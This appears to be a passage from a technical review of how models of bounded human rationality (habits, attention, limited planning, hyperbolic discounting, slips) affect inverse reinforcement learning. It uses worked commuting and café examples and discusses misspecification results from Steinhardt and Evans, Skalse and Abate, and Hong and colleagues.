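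Steiner and the reader ended up fairly close. Steiner accepted that people want things in the ordinary sense, and objected only to a unique, privileged route from a person's physical state to her wants. The reader agreed that there was no such route, at least without much more psychology and philosophy. Three problems remained. Wants change over time, people use several models of themselves, and all these models are fallible and work only within limits. The reader thought the limits were the serious problem, and that solving it would take either philosophy or a study of how people revise concepts that stop working.

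Another reader complained that the comparison with a thermostat leaves out introspection. People can examine their own desires, so a good model of those desires has to include that ability, which makes the problem much harder. Steiner mostly agreed, but he expected less from introspection, which he thought was better at producing talk than at assigning a number to every state of the universe. He also noted that dividing the mind into a part that introspects and a part that doesn't is another abstraction that someone has to choose.

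### A mind with several parts

Jan Kulveit suggests in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* that a person may not be a single agent at all. His best guess is that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will report and acts to make some of those predictions come true. Evolution has added parts that each track something, such as hunger or social status, and prompt action when it is off target. Each part might fit an agent model quite well, with its own utility function (much the same thing as a reward function). But the person's behaviour results from competition among the parts, and there may be no single utility function behind it.

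He illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose an observer records only the joint results, such as both defecting in one round and only the second player defecting in the next, and treats them as one agent's choices. The observer will generally find no consistent preferences behind them.

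Kulveit also doubts that goals and beliefs can be cleanly separated. If the brain acts to fulfil its predictions, someone who firmly expects to fail may act in ways that make her fail. An observer could explain this by her belief that she will fail or by a wish to fail, and on Kulveit's account there may be no fact about which explanation is right. Kulveit says that he has no formal training in neuroscience. In the discussion he gave a credence of 95% to the claim that brains predict their input, 60% to the claim that action works the same way, and 80% to the link with a mind of many parts.

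One reader accepted Kulveit's overall conclusion but not his argument for it. At least one version of the theory reproduces ordinary expected-utility planning perfectly, so preferring the theory to an agent model need not change any prediction about what people do. The reader also thought it would be good news if a mind were made up of agents, each with its own utility function, because an AI could serve all of them if somebody found a fair way to divide things among them. Kulveit replied that limited computing power was the other key ingredient, and he thought it explained most biases whichever theory was right.

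A fair division among several goals can look quite different from the pursuit of one. Suppose one part of a woman values each evening at work by a constant amount, and another part values each evening at home in the same way. If a modeller adds the two values with fixed weights, the best plan is to spend all five evenings at work or all five at home, unless the weights balance exactly, in which case any mixture is equally good. But she spends three at work and two at home every week, as if the parts had struck a bargain. The modeller can still write a reward function that peaks at three and two. It would fit her record perfectly, but it could fail once a new manager starts texting her at six and strengthens one side of the bargain.

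People disagree about whether agents combine into larger agents. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker argues that agents who always accept a guaranteed gain lose this property when they form a group, so a market isn't an agent. This speaker adds that the people in the market may also be more like markets than agents. The other speaker insists that efficient agents do combine into agents.

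Kulveit expects people to look most like single agents when one part is in control or when the parts have struck a bargain. An agent model therefore works better in narrow settings. People who exchange shares for money are fairly hard to exploit, but many will trade money, free time and friendship at very different rates in different situations. The model is thus more reliable for a commuter choosing a route than for the same commuter deciding whether to move abroad for a job.

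### Friedman's "as if" defence

Economists have an older defence of models that are false in detail. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), Milton Friedman argued that critics should judge a theory by its predictions and not by how realistic its assumptions are. A theory that assumes an expert billiard player knows the equations of motion and can solve them on the spot will predict his shots very well, even though he can't. Friedman thought firms likewise behave as if they were maximising profit, however their managers actually make decisions, because competition tends to eliminate firms that don't.

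Causal abstraction supports him up to a point. Its condition is that the two routes give the same answer, which does not require the player to have equations in his head. However, the condition covers every allowed intervention, and a record of successful predictions tests only those that have already happened. If nobody intervened while the theorist was watching, the record tests only the case with no intervention.

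If the billiard table is tilted by two degrees, the equations give the new shot at once, but a player who learned on level tables will probably miss for a while. Someone who actually solved equations in his head would adjust immediately, but his record on level tables would have been exactly the same, so no number of past shots could have told the two apart. The argument about firms has a similar gap. If firms look like profit maximisers because of competition, they may respond to a new tax as the theory predicts only after those that respond badly have had time to fail.

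Friedman saw part of this when he noted that the law of falling bodies works for a heavy ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather. He wanted a theory to specify the circumstances in which it holds, and he wanted theorists to test it on facts they hadn't yet observed. But saying that people act "as if" a theory were true doesn't identify those circumstances. To find out whether the model of the billiard player holds on tilted tables, someone has to test him on them or learn enough about how he aims to know what he relies on.

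## Models of people who reason with limits

A modeller who knows something about how people make decisions can build it into the planner without changing the reward function. The person in the model still wants to be at work by nine, but she may follow a habit, overlook something, give in to temptation or stop planning too soon. The Boltzmann rule treats all of these as random noise. Researchers have built several more specific planners, each of which corrects a particular mismatch with real people.

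### Departing from habit at a cost

Suppose the colleague's usual road has reopened, but roadworks make the drive take an hour. The train still takes 50 minutes, so it is better by 1 when every ten minutes of travel counts as −1. But she is used to driving, and if she didn't think about it, she would drive nine mornings in ten.

Write q for this habitual policy, U for the value of each option and p for the policy she ends up with. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, model a person who chooses p to make the following as large as possible:

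Σ p(a) U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) ln(p(a) / q(a))

The left-hand sum is the average value of what she does. The right-hand sum is the divergence of p from q, which is zero if she sticks to her habit and grows as she moves away from it. It represents the effort of deliberating, and 1/β is the weight given to that effort.

To find the best p, define p\*(a) = q(a) × exp(β × U(a)) / Z, where Z is the sum of q(b) × exp(β × U(b)) over all options b. Taking logarithms gives β × U(a) = ln(p\*(a) / q(a)) + ln Z. Substituting this into the expression above makes q cancel, which leaves

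(1/β) × [ln Z − Σ p(a) ln(p(a) / p\*(a))]

Z does not depend on p. The remaining sum is the divergence of p from p\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. So the best policy is p\* itself:

p(a) = q(a) × exp(β × U(a)) / Z

The colleague takes the train on 23% of mornings when β is 1 and on 94% when β is 5. Always taking the train would raise her average value by 0.9, but when β is 1 it would also require 2.3 in effort (the natural logarithm of 10), so she shifts only partly from her habit towards the train. If she had no habit and q were even, q would cancel, leaving the Boltzmann rule, which gives 73% when β is 1.

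Ortega and Braun use three requirements to derive a logarithmic cost for narrowing down a set of possibilities. The cost must depend only on how probable the result was beforehand, the costs of successive steps must sum to the total cost, and less probable results must cost more.

The habit term also handles the second, identical train, which was a problem for the Boltzmann rule. If the two trains share the old train's 10% of q, her chance of going by rail stays at 23%. The modeller has to know that the trains are alike in order to split q this way, because the formula doesn't contain that information.

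The formula's weakness is that divergence is an odd measure of effort. Someone may need an hour to work out that a familiar option is best, and the formula counts this as zero effort. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), an earlier paper by the same researchers, left to future work how its measure of effort relates to the time and memory that a computation needs.

The formula also can't describe a driver who knows that the road is closed and drives to the barrier anyway. Because it multiplies habit by value, a bad enough outcome makes an action very unlikely, however strong the habit. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) suggests that a robot could model a person as a mixture of a default policy and a Boltzmann policy, following one on some occasions and the other on the rest. If the colleague acts from pure habit on 30% of mornings, and her habit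 is to drive nine times in ten, she goes to the barrier on at least 27% of mornings, however much she hates it. The mixture fits reflexes better, but it overpredicts habits that people drop as soon as the outcome matters.

### Choosing how much to think

People often drop habits when it matters. Suppose comparing routes on her phone takes the colleague five minutes and usually saves her three, so she is right not to bother. When the road closes and the comparison would save her twenty minutes, she is right to do it. Her goal and the time it takes to compare routes are the same on both days.

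Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed this idea in 2020 as resource-rational analysis. As *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) explains, it puts the cost of cognitive resources into the person's utility function. In outline, she picks the way of thinking m that maximises

(expected value of the action that m leads to) − (cost of m)

Because thinking takes time and effort, a rule of thumb that would otherwise look irrational can be the best choice. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) reports that a model by Lieder and Griffiths, in which people learn which strategy suits which problem, captured how people's strategies varied with context and carried over to new problems. It also describes later work by Callaway and colleagues, who treated planning as a series of decisions about which part of the future to imagine next and when to stop. This problem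 is harder than choosing a strategy because the value of imagining one step depends on what the person will imagine after it.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, give a version for attention that a modeller can fit to behaviour. A driver notices some set C of the objects around her, plans perfectly as if nothing else existed, and then drives in the real world. The worth of noticing C is

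V(C) − (number of objects in C)

where V(C) is how well the resulting plan really turns out. If she wants to overtake, noticing the car in the passing lane is well worth a point because it prevents a crash. Noticing a car parked on the verge costs a point and changes nothing. The probability that she notices exactly C is proportional to the exponential of this worth plus a bias term, which allows for a driver from southern California who has never learned to look out for ice.

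Banerjee and colleagues then tested whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could model such a driver. They simulated 100 trips by a driver who tended to overlook ice, and gave the learner the true rewards for reaching the goal and for hitting things. The learner could also fit the amount of noise, a rate of random choices, the discount factor and an invented reward for driving on ice. Even so, the fitted driver behaved more erratically than the simulated one and sometimes missed the goal. The simulated driver had crossed two ice patches about equally often, while the fitted one crossed the first and mostly avoided the second, so the invented reward did not reproduce the effect of overlooking ice.

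Fitting the right kind of model worked better. Across 1,000 simulated drivers, the researchers recovered the biases about ice and traffic cones well, but not the bias about parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so bad that a driver looks out for parked cars whatever her bias, so her driving reveals little about that bias. A second test used real road scenes, but its drivers were also simulated. The method also assumes that the modeller already knows what the driver wants and that the driver notices nothing new after setting off.

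*More Than Irrational* (2025) similarly adds limited memory. Resource-rational analysis in general is harder to test than these special cases. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) objects that Lieder and Griffiths did not state it as a probability model over what a researcher can and cannot observe, which is necessary for fitting it to data. Costs chosen after seeing the behaviour, like goals added at that stage, can also explain almost any action, so they need independent evidence, such as response times or what people look at.

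### Preferences that reverse as the date approaches

No amount of costly thinking in these models makes someone prefer the larger of two rewards on Monday and the smaller on Friday. Hyperbolic discounting does. It values a reward R after a delay of d days at

R / (1 + k × d)

where k measures impatience. With k at 1, a reward of 6 after one day is worth 3 and a reward of 10 after three days is worth 2.5, so she takes the 6. Delay both by five more days and the 6 is worth 0.86 while the 10 is worth 1.11, so she prefers the 10. A fixed discount factor per day can't produce this reversal. Under the hyperbolic formula, a day's wait matters a great deal when it begins now and hardly at all when it begins next year.

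Her response to the reversal depends on whether she expects it. Suppose that today she prefers 10 on day eight to 6 on day six, and can change her choice later. On day four she values the two equally, and after that she prefers the 6. A naive agent assumes her current preference will last, so she makes no arrangements and ends up with the 6. A sophisticated agent predicts the change and would give up as much as 0.25 in today's value to lock in the 10 now.

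Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022) illustrate the same distinction in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*. A person prefers a vegan restaurant to a doughnut shop, but the shortest route to the restaurant passes the shop. She sets off expecting to resist, gives in when the shop is close, and regrets it afterwards. A sophisticated agent would have taken a route two steps longer that avoids the shop. Çelikok and colleagues want a self-driving car to make such detours for people who wouldn't make them themselves, but they tested the idea only on simulated people.

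The formula reproduces the reversal but doesn't explain it. It treats delay as the only thing that matters, so if the smell of doughnuts is what changes her choice, the modeller will record it as impatience and wrongly expect her to be just as impatient about her savings. Naive and sophisticated agents both take the 6 if they can't commit in advance, so the modeller can tell them apart only when someone offers her a way to bind herself. A helper who wants to serve her preferences still has to decide whether her real ranking is the one she has a week away or the one she has outside the shop.

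### Plans that stop too soon

Even a patient, attentive person with no habits can fail because a problem is too long to think through. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues model people who plan a little, act, and plan again. One of their test problems is a maze with three coloured gems, some behind locked doors, where each key can be used only once.

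The agent first draws a random search budget, the number of positions it may examine before acting. It then searches for a route to its goal. For each position, it adds the length of the route there to a rough estimate of the distance remaining, and it tends to look next at the position with the smallest total, with some randomness. When the budget runs out, it follows the route to the last position it examined. It plans again only when it reaches the end of that route or something unexpected happens. The agent may therefore use its only key on a door that seems to lead towards the gem, and find a second locked door behind it.

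To infer the goal, an observer has to invert this planner, reasoning from the moves back to the goal. Sequential Inverse Plan Search does this by keeping a set of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. After each new move, it extends only the plans that have run out, gives more weight to guesses that predicted the move, and occasionally replaces poor guesses with new ones. It avoids computing a complete plan for every possible goal in advance, which the usual Boltzmann approach requires.

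Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed eight people ten paths through the maze, six of them clumsy or failed, and asked which gem the agent was after. Their method's answers correlated with the average human answers at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann model. When the agent turned back to fetch a different key, people quickly changed their minds about its goal. The Boltzmann model's estimate changed slowly because the model assumes noise in each action, which makes it quite likely that someone will undo a step for no reason. The study was a small pilot, but the cause of the difference is clear enough.

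Three quarters of the way along a path, the search method ranked the true gem first in 74% of cases, while the Boltzmann model did so in 33%, no better than guessing among three. But much of that gap comes from computing power, since the Boltzmann model had not finished its calculations. A version that was given the whole path in advance, and so knew which positions to calculate, scored 80%. The search method also had an advantage because its own planner had generated the clumsy paths. On paths from five real players it still scored 79%, and 73% in a game of spelling words with lettered blocks. In the block game, its accuracy fell to 43% when the simulated agents judged distance more crudely than the method assumed.

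It also needs a list of possible goals to choose from. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) removes that requirement for robots that learn from demonstrations by writing each goal as a short program with subgoals and ordering rules.

### Reading a person's budget from her choices

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, estimate both what each person wants and how far ahead that person plans. They object that the Boltzmann rule accounts for how good an option is but not for how hard it is to find. For example, a person might walk to the better of two exits in a maze where the way is obvious, but to the worse one in a maze where the better exit lies behind several turnings. If the route to the better exit is equally long in both mazes, the Boltzmann rule predicts the same choice in each.

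Their model averages over possible budgets b:

P(action) = Σ P(b) × P(action, given that she stops planning after b steps)

Fitting the model could take a long time if the modeller had to run the planner separately for every budget. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using planners that can stop at any point and still return an answer. A single run of 20 steps therefore also produces the answers for every smaller budget.

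In a maze with five exits, a model that infers each agent's planning budget predicted 44% of next moves exactly, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model and 16% for a planner that always looked 20 steps ahead. The moves came from simulated agents that planned just as the model assumes, so the result shows only that the method can recover budgets when its assumptions are true.

The model's gains nearly disappeared when it was tested on people. It predicted 44.17% of moves in human chess games, compared with 43.77% for a rival that fitted a different setting of the same search and 42.06% for plain imitation. In a game where one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out, the model scored 84.0% and the Boltzmann version 83.9% when the researchers grouped players by skill. When they grouped rounds by difficulty instead, the model scored 82.7% and the Boltzmann version 83.5%.

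The budgets were more informative. They were larger for stronger chess players and for players who faced stronger opponents or had more time per move. Jacob, quoted in MIT EECS's *To build a better AI helper*, suggests using this to build an assistant that could step in before an expected mistake. Knowing that someone tends to stop three moves too early may help such an assistant more than an extra fraction of a percentage point in accuracy.

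One budget per person is still too simple, since people look further ahead in some situations than in others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lets the depth of planning change from moment to moment. The method trains several planners on one shared reward function, and each adds up the reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for everything later. Another component mixes the planners according to the situation.

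The model was fitted to data from 52 people crossing a simulated street and 47 driving on a simulated highway. On episodes held back from training, its most likely action matched what the person did 65% of the time on the street and 72% on the highway, compared with 55% and 63% for standard inverse reinforcement learning. A version that kept the mixture of planners fixed within each episode reached 62% and 68%, so part of the gain came just from having several planners.

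A statistical model that copied people's actions directly did better still, with 69% and 79%. But when each model played the game itself, the agent model came slightly closer to matching how often each person got across the street or past all the cars. Small errors in single actions can add up to a different result, so move-by-move accuracy is a poor guide to which model is better for planning.

### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

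People also fail in ways that have nothing to do with shallow planning. They misremember what they were trying to do, or their hand slips. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, extend the replanning agent of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues to cover both. They write the agent as a probabilistic program, a program that makes some of its choices at random, so that an observer can ask which goals would make it produce the behaviour seen. In outline, each step runs as follows:

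```
with probability e1:
    replace the goal with a garbled version of it,
    or restore the original if it is already garbled
if the plan has run out or does not fit the situation:
    draw a search budget
    search that far towards the current goal
    add the result to the plan
take the planned action,
    but with probability e2 take some other action instead
```

An agent stacking lettered blocks to spell "cower" produced "cwoer". People watching recognised the intended word as soon as all its letters were in the tower, and so did the program. A Boltzmann model kept giving "cower" and "power" equal probability until the agent had corrected the spelling. In the maze with the gems, people recognised that an agent wanted the red gem as soon as it wasted a key and put that gem out of reach. The Boltzmann model instead raised the probability of the yellow gem, because the agent could still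 reach that one.

Over 16 paths in each game, the program's inferences correlated with the average human inferences at 0.88 and 0.89, higher than any simpler model's. But when slips were the only mistakes in the maze, models that included only slips did slightly better. In the block game, the Boltzmann model also handled short-sighted plans well, because the agent had to undo only one or two moves, which the model could treat as noise.

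The study's design favours the program, because the researchers designed the paths to display particular mistakes and adjusted each model's settings separately for every path, which helps models with more settings. The correlations are with observers' conclusions, so they are evidence about how people interpret mistakes, not how often people make them. To predict real slips and muddles, a modeller needs to estimate e1 and e2 from records of real behaviour.

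### More mechanisms, less certain goals

Each of these mechanisms gives the modeller another way to explain the same behaviour. Take the colleague who rides the train on 23% of mornings. If she has a strong habit of driving and a β of 1, then the train is better for her by 1. A modeller who leaves out the habit and keeps β at 1 will conclude that driving is better for her by 1.2. Another modeller could set her habit at 77% driving and conclude that she doesn't care either way. All three models fit her record exactly and make the same prediction for next week.

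The models disagree once the habit is gone. If she moves to a new city with the same travel times and no routine, the model with a strong habit predicts that she will take the train 73% of the time, the model without a habit predicts 23%, and the model in which she is indifferent predicts 50%. A short planning horizon would be a fourth explanation, in which she would love the train but has never thought the connection through. A modeller using only the Boltzmann rule would have had a single answer, which is wrong about which option she prefers if the habit is real.

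Richer planners don't always make goals harder to identify. Banerjee and colleagues' driver, who overlooked ice, behaved in a way that no fitted preference about ice could reproduce, so behaviour in varied enough situations can rule out some explanations. In Kim and colleagues' study, the reward functions from the standard and the richer model agreed fairly closely, with average correlations of about 0.75 on the street and 0.86 on the highway. The estimates of how people changed their planning depth near another car were much less stable, and on the highway they barely agreed from one training run to the next. Agreement between two models doesn't show that either has found what people want, since both could make the same mistake.

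Evidence about one mechanism at a time would help more than a longer record of the same choices. Kim and colleagues propose putting people under time pressure, which should shorten their planning. If a modeller then has to change the reward function to explain their choices, the model probably represents a limit on thinking as a preference.

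## Inferring preferences from behaviour, and the errors a wrong model causes

Inverse reinforcement learning uses a model of how a person plans to infer the reward function that best explains what the person did. An error in that model does more harm here than in prediction, because a modeller can check a predicted action against what the person actually does but can't observe the reward function to check the inferred one.

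### Working backwards from actions

The Bayesian version begins with a prior, P(R), which is the probability that the modeller gives to each candidate reward function R before seeing any behaviour. The planner supplies the probability of each observed action under each candidate, and Bayes' rule combines them:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the situations the person was in and a₁ to aₙ are the actions she took. The modeller then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Every factor except the prior comes from the planner, so an error in the planner enters the calculation again with each observation. The method is also slow. The modeller has to solve the person's planning problem again for every candidate, so most researchers approximate.

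Maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues set out in 2008, returns one best-fitting reward function instead of a probability for each candidate. It assumes that the person collects as much reward as she can while keeping her actions as random as possible. In the usual version, her policy maximises the discounted sum over time of

R + α × H

where H is the entropy of her choice. Entropy is zero if she always does the same thing and highest if she picks evenly among her options, and α sets how much randomness counts against reward. The resulting policy follows the Boltzmann rule with β equal to 1/α, except that the values also count the randomness of her later choices. The modeller adjusts the reward function until the recorded actions are as probable as possible. If the colleague takes the train on 73 mornings in 100 and α is 1, the best fit makes the train better than the detour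 by ln(73/27), or about 1. According to Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, researchers prefer this method in practice because it copes better with large problems.

### The closed café

Suppose someone walks to a café that has already shut. The case comes from Steinhardt and Evans, two AI researchers whose essay on wrong models in IRL is part of the AI Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning, but the numbers here are invented. Perhaps she wanted coffee, or perhaps she just wanted a walk, and the modeller starts out thinking the two equally likely. Someone who wants a walk takes this route with probability 0.3. Someone who wants coffee and knows that the café is shut takes it with probability 0.05. If the modeller assumes that she knew, then

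P(coffee | route) = (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 14%

Now suppose there is an even chance that she thought the café was open. If she thought so and wanted coffee, she would take the route with probability 0.9. The probability that she takes the route if she wants coffee rises to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475, and the probability that she wanted coffee rises to 61%. Her behaviour and the prior are the same in both calculations. Coffee becomes the more likely goal once the chance that she thought the café was open exceeds 29%.

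More data makes the mistake worse. Suppose the café closes early without notice on three separate days and she walks there each time. The modeller who assumes that she always knew ends up assigning coffee a probability of less than 0.5%, while the modeller who allows an even chance of ignorance on each occasion assigns it 80%.

### Wrong about actions, information or plans

Steinhardt and Evans sort such errors by what the modeller gets wrong, such as which actions are available to the person. If the modeller wrongly thinks a person could have done something, her failure to do it looks like a strong wish to avoid it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that errors about a person's options can be catastrophic.

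It can also be hard to say what someone did. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video of two pilots flying a plane, in which a nudge of the controls or a nod may be an important action. If one of the pilots is attacked and hits back by reflex, it is debatable whether the blow is evidence of his values. Software that labels actions in videos will either treat it as evidence or not, and the IRL algorithm can't correct the label because it never observes the mental process that led to the blow. Clicks on a website are much easier to label, but they reveal little about what people want away from their computers.

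The café example involves an error about information, as does the case of someone who takes a drug widely known not to work. She may believe that it works, she may have picked up the wrong pill, or she may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. Someone who keeps forgetting her password could look as if she enjoys resetting it. A later example of the same kind of error is the driver who overlooked ice in Banerjee and colleagues' 2025 study.

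Long-term plans make preferences harder to infer, partly because the data rarely follows one person for long enough. Websites hold short records of many people, which don't show who changed. If a candidate's support rises by two points after a speech, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her while 4% switched away. Even a company that follows one person for years sees only part of her life. It may record a student reading course notes every night but not the exam she passed or the internship she got as a result.

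### Alice puts it off

Steinhardt and Evans also simulated an error about bias. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working reduces her utility by 1 and later earns her a reward R, minus a small amount that grows with each day's delay. She does the task on the last possible day. The modeller has to infer R from seeing only whether she works or waits each day.

An agent who plans perfectly would do the task on the first day or never, since waiting only reduces the reward. The "Optimal" model assumes such planning plus an unknown amount of random noise. After Alice has waited six days, it assigns a very high probability to R being less than 1, which means that she doesn't care enough about the task to do it. When she does the task on day nine, the model attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of R returns to just above the prior mean.

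The "Possibly Discounting" model also allows for hyperbolic discounting, which gives today's effort more weight than the later reward. It never assigns a high probability to the hypothesis that Alice doesn't care. An assistant that used the Optimal model on day six might drop the task from her calendar just when she needed a reminder. Still, the better model did well because the researchers had included the right bias as an option, and someone modelling a real Alice would have to guess which bias to include.

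### Ninety-nine dull days

Inference from behaviour sometimes yields the wrong goal because that goal predicts better. Suppose a woman spends 99 days on dull work to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which she enjoys dull work correctly predicts what she does on 99 of the 100 days. A model with the correct goal could be right every day, but only if its other details are nearly perfect.

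A small error can be enough to favour the wrong goal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the "enjoys it" model gives dull work a probability of 99% every day, including day 100, when she does something else. The model with the correct goal gives 99% to what she does on day 100, but only 94% to dull work on each earlier day, because it slightly overestimates how often she will take a day off. Multiplying the daily probabilities makes her behaviour about 1.7 times as likely under the wrong goal as under the right one. With 90% in place of 94%, it would be over 100 times as likely.

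The wrong goal also produces wrong predictions as soon as circumstances change, although no test on the first 99 days would reveal the error. If somebody offers her a short cut to the achievement on day 50, the "enjoys it" model wrongly predicts that she will turn it down and carry on.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the reply that real records contain more detail than this. The way someone studies, for example, shows that she is preparing for an exam, and a model with the right goal should predict those details better. They find this reasonable but point to the history of language modelling. Linguistic theory gives sentences a tree structure, yet models that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted the next word better than models that used the tree. The tree mattered mainly in rare cases, which contributed little to the score. Steinhardt and Evans tentatively suggest identifying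 the predictions that depend most on the goal, such as the one about day 100, and concentrating on getting those right.

### Which errors each planner tolerates

These cases show that a wrong planner can mislead, but not how wrong it has to be. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the exact conditions under which this happens for the standard planners. They assume unlimited data, so the learner (the IRL algorithm) has the person's exact policy. The person produces that policy from her true reward function using a planner g. The learner assumes another planner, f, and finds a reward function that would produce the same policy under f.

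They then judge the answer by two standards. The weaker requires the learnt reward function to have the same best policies as the true one. The stricter requires it to rank all policies in the same order, which matters for any system that must choose between imperfect plans.

| Planner the learner assumes | Learner finds the right best policies if | Learner ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
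| Perfect choice | the assumption is exactly true | never guaranteed |
| Boltzmann rule | the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | she follows the Boltzmann rule, with any β |
| Maximum entropy | no simple condition is known | she follows the maximum-entropy rule, with any α |

Suppose the train is worth −5 to the colleague, the detour −6, and a trip to the barrier and back −13. She takes the train nine mornings in ten and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. She isn't following the Boltzmann rule, but a learner that assumes she is will still correctly conclude that she likes the train best, because her best option is also her most frequent one. However, it will also conclude that the detour and the barrier are equally bad, because she chooses each 5% of the time. If the trains stop running, an assistant with the inferred reward function would have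 no reason to keep her away from the barrier.

If she has a strong habit of driving and takes the better train on only 23% of mornings, even the weaker guarantee no longer holds. If β is the same in all situations, getting it wrong doesn't change the ranking, because the error scales all the values by the same factor. If she chooses more carefully on some days than on others, only the guarantee about her best policies still holds.

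The maximum-entropy rule fits the weaker condition less neatly because, like Pitis's version of the Boltzmann rule, it gives extra value to choices that leave more options open. With α at 1, a junction leading to two roads worth −5.5 each is worth −5.5 + ln 2, or about −4.8. A person following the rule therefore chooses the junction more often than a single road worth −5, even though that road is better than either of the other two.

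### Nearly right may not be enough

None of these planners guarantees that the learner will identify the correct optimal policies if it assumes the wrong discount factor or the wrong transitions. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would still lead to a similar ranking of policies. A year later, they showed that it might not.

Suppose a woman can go straight home after work or stop at a bar first, and her discount factor is 0.9 per step. Under a plain reward function, going to the bar gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0. Under a hangover function, going to the bar gives 91 and the next step gives -100. She discounts the -100 to -90, so the bar is still worth 1 overall and she behaves the same way under both functions. If her discount factor were 0.95, the -100 would count as -95, and under the hangover function the bar would be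 worth 4 less than going home.

A learner can't tell from a person's behaviour which reward function she has, so if it assumes the wrong discount factor, it may infer one that ranks her options in the wrong order. This can happen even with a closer guess. At 0.901, the order still reverses if going to the bar is worth 9,001 and the hangover is worth -10,000.

To measure how bad such errors are, Skalse and Abate needed a distance between reward functions. Comparing the raw numbers would be misleading, because multiplying every reward by ten changes the numbers greatly without changing the ranking, and two reward functions with tiny values can have nearly equal numbers but opposite rankings. Their measure first removes differences that can't affect the ranking, which for a one-off choice means subtracting each function's average value. It then scales both functions to the same length and takes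 half the straight-line distance between them.

The distance is 0 when two functions rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite ways. A function that is indifferent between all policies is at a distance of 0.5 from any that isn't. A small distance also limits how much a system can lose, as measured by the person's true function, when it follows the learnt one. In the example with the three routes, the learnt function is 0.45 from the true one. It correctly identifies her favourite route, but it is only slightly closer to the true function than an indifferent function would be.

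If the model's discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, no guarantee below 0.5 is possible. For example, suppose a walker is on a slippery grid, where a step to the right takes her straight right or diagonally to either side of it, with equal probability. One reward function gives her 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Moves to the left have the opposite signs. She walks right under both reward functions, but on dry ground, where every step goes straight, she would walk right under the first and left under the second. The closed café is a more ordinary example of wrong transitions, because the walker and the modeller disagreed about where the walk would lead.

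Small errors in the record can be just as serious. With β at 1, someone who prefers the train by 0.01 takes it 50.25% of the time, compared with 49.75% for someone who prefers the detour by 0.01. Skalse and Abate proved that opposite rankings can produce almost identical behaviour under any planner whose policy varies smoothly with the reward function, including the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy planners. Excluding very small reward functions doesn't help, because a large function can still produce a tiny preference when its rewards offset each other, as with the evening and the hangover.

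This result is less alarming for someone who really is almost indifferent, since she loses little if a system books the wrong option. The measure doesn't reflect how small this loss is because it scales every function to the same length. But people also choose almost at random when they are rushed or confused, so someone whose choices are split nearly evenly may still have a strong preference.

All these results concern worst cases, so one odd pair of reward functions is enough to invalidate a guarantee. Ruling out such pairs might restore it. For example, if only one transition carries any reward, a wrong discount factor doesn't change which policies are best. But the person's true reward function has to be among those that remain, and nobody can be sure of that for human values in general. Skalse and Abate recommend examining learnt reward functions carefully, combining IRL with other kinds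 of data, and using planning methods that allow for error in the reward function.

### When small errors stay small

Hong and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they also began with a worst case. For any problem with continuous actions and any set of observations, they could construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly like the assumed planner but whose true reward function is very far from the inferred one. They did this by making the person overvalue a tiny range of actions around those in the data, a coincidence they thought unlikely in practice.

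Their positive result needs an extra condition, strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a number in the reward function has begun to make an action less likely, raising it further must never make the action more likely again. Under this condition,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the real and the assumed policy

where c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the reward moves away from its best value. Improving the model of the person therefore lowers the ceiling on the error. Many simple biases seem to satisfy the condition, but Hong and colleagues also found a small grid on which going up is the best move when the goal is worth little or a lot, and not in between.

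The ceiling can be very high. When a person has wrong beliefs about transitions, they bound the divergence by the size of her error multiplied by

2 × number of actions × largest reward / (1 − γ)²

One of the paper's test problems has five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, which makes the multiplier 75,000. An error of 0.01 would then allow a divergence of 750, yet the reward being inferred could only lie between 1 and 4. So the formula is evidence that errors in the inferred reward shrink as models improve, but it is little help in estimating how large they are.

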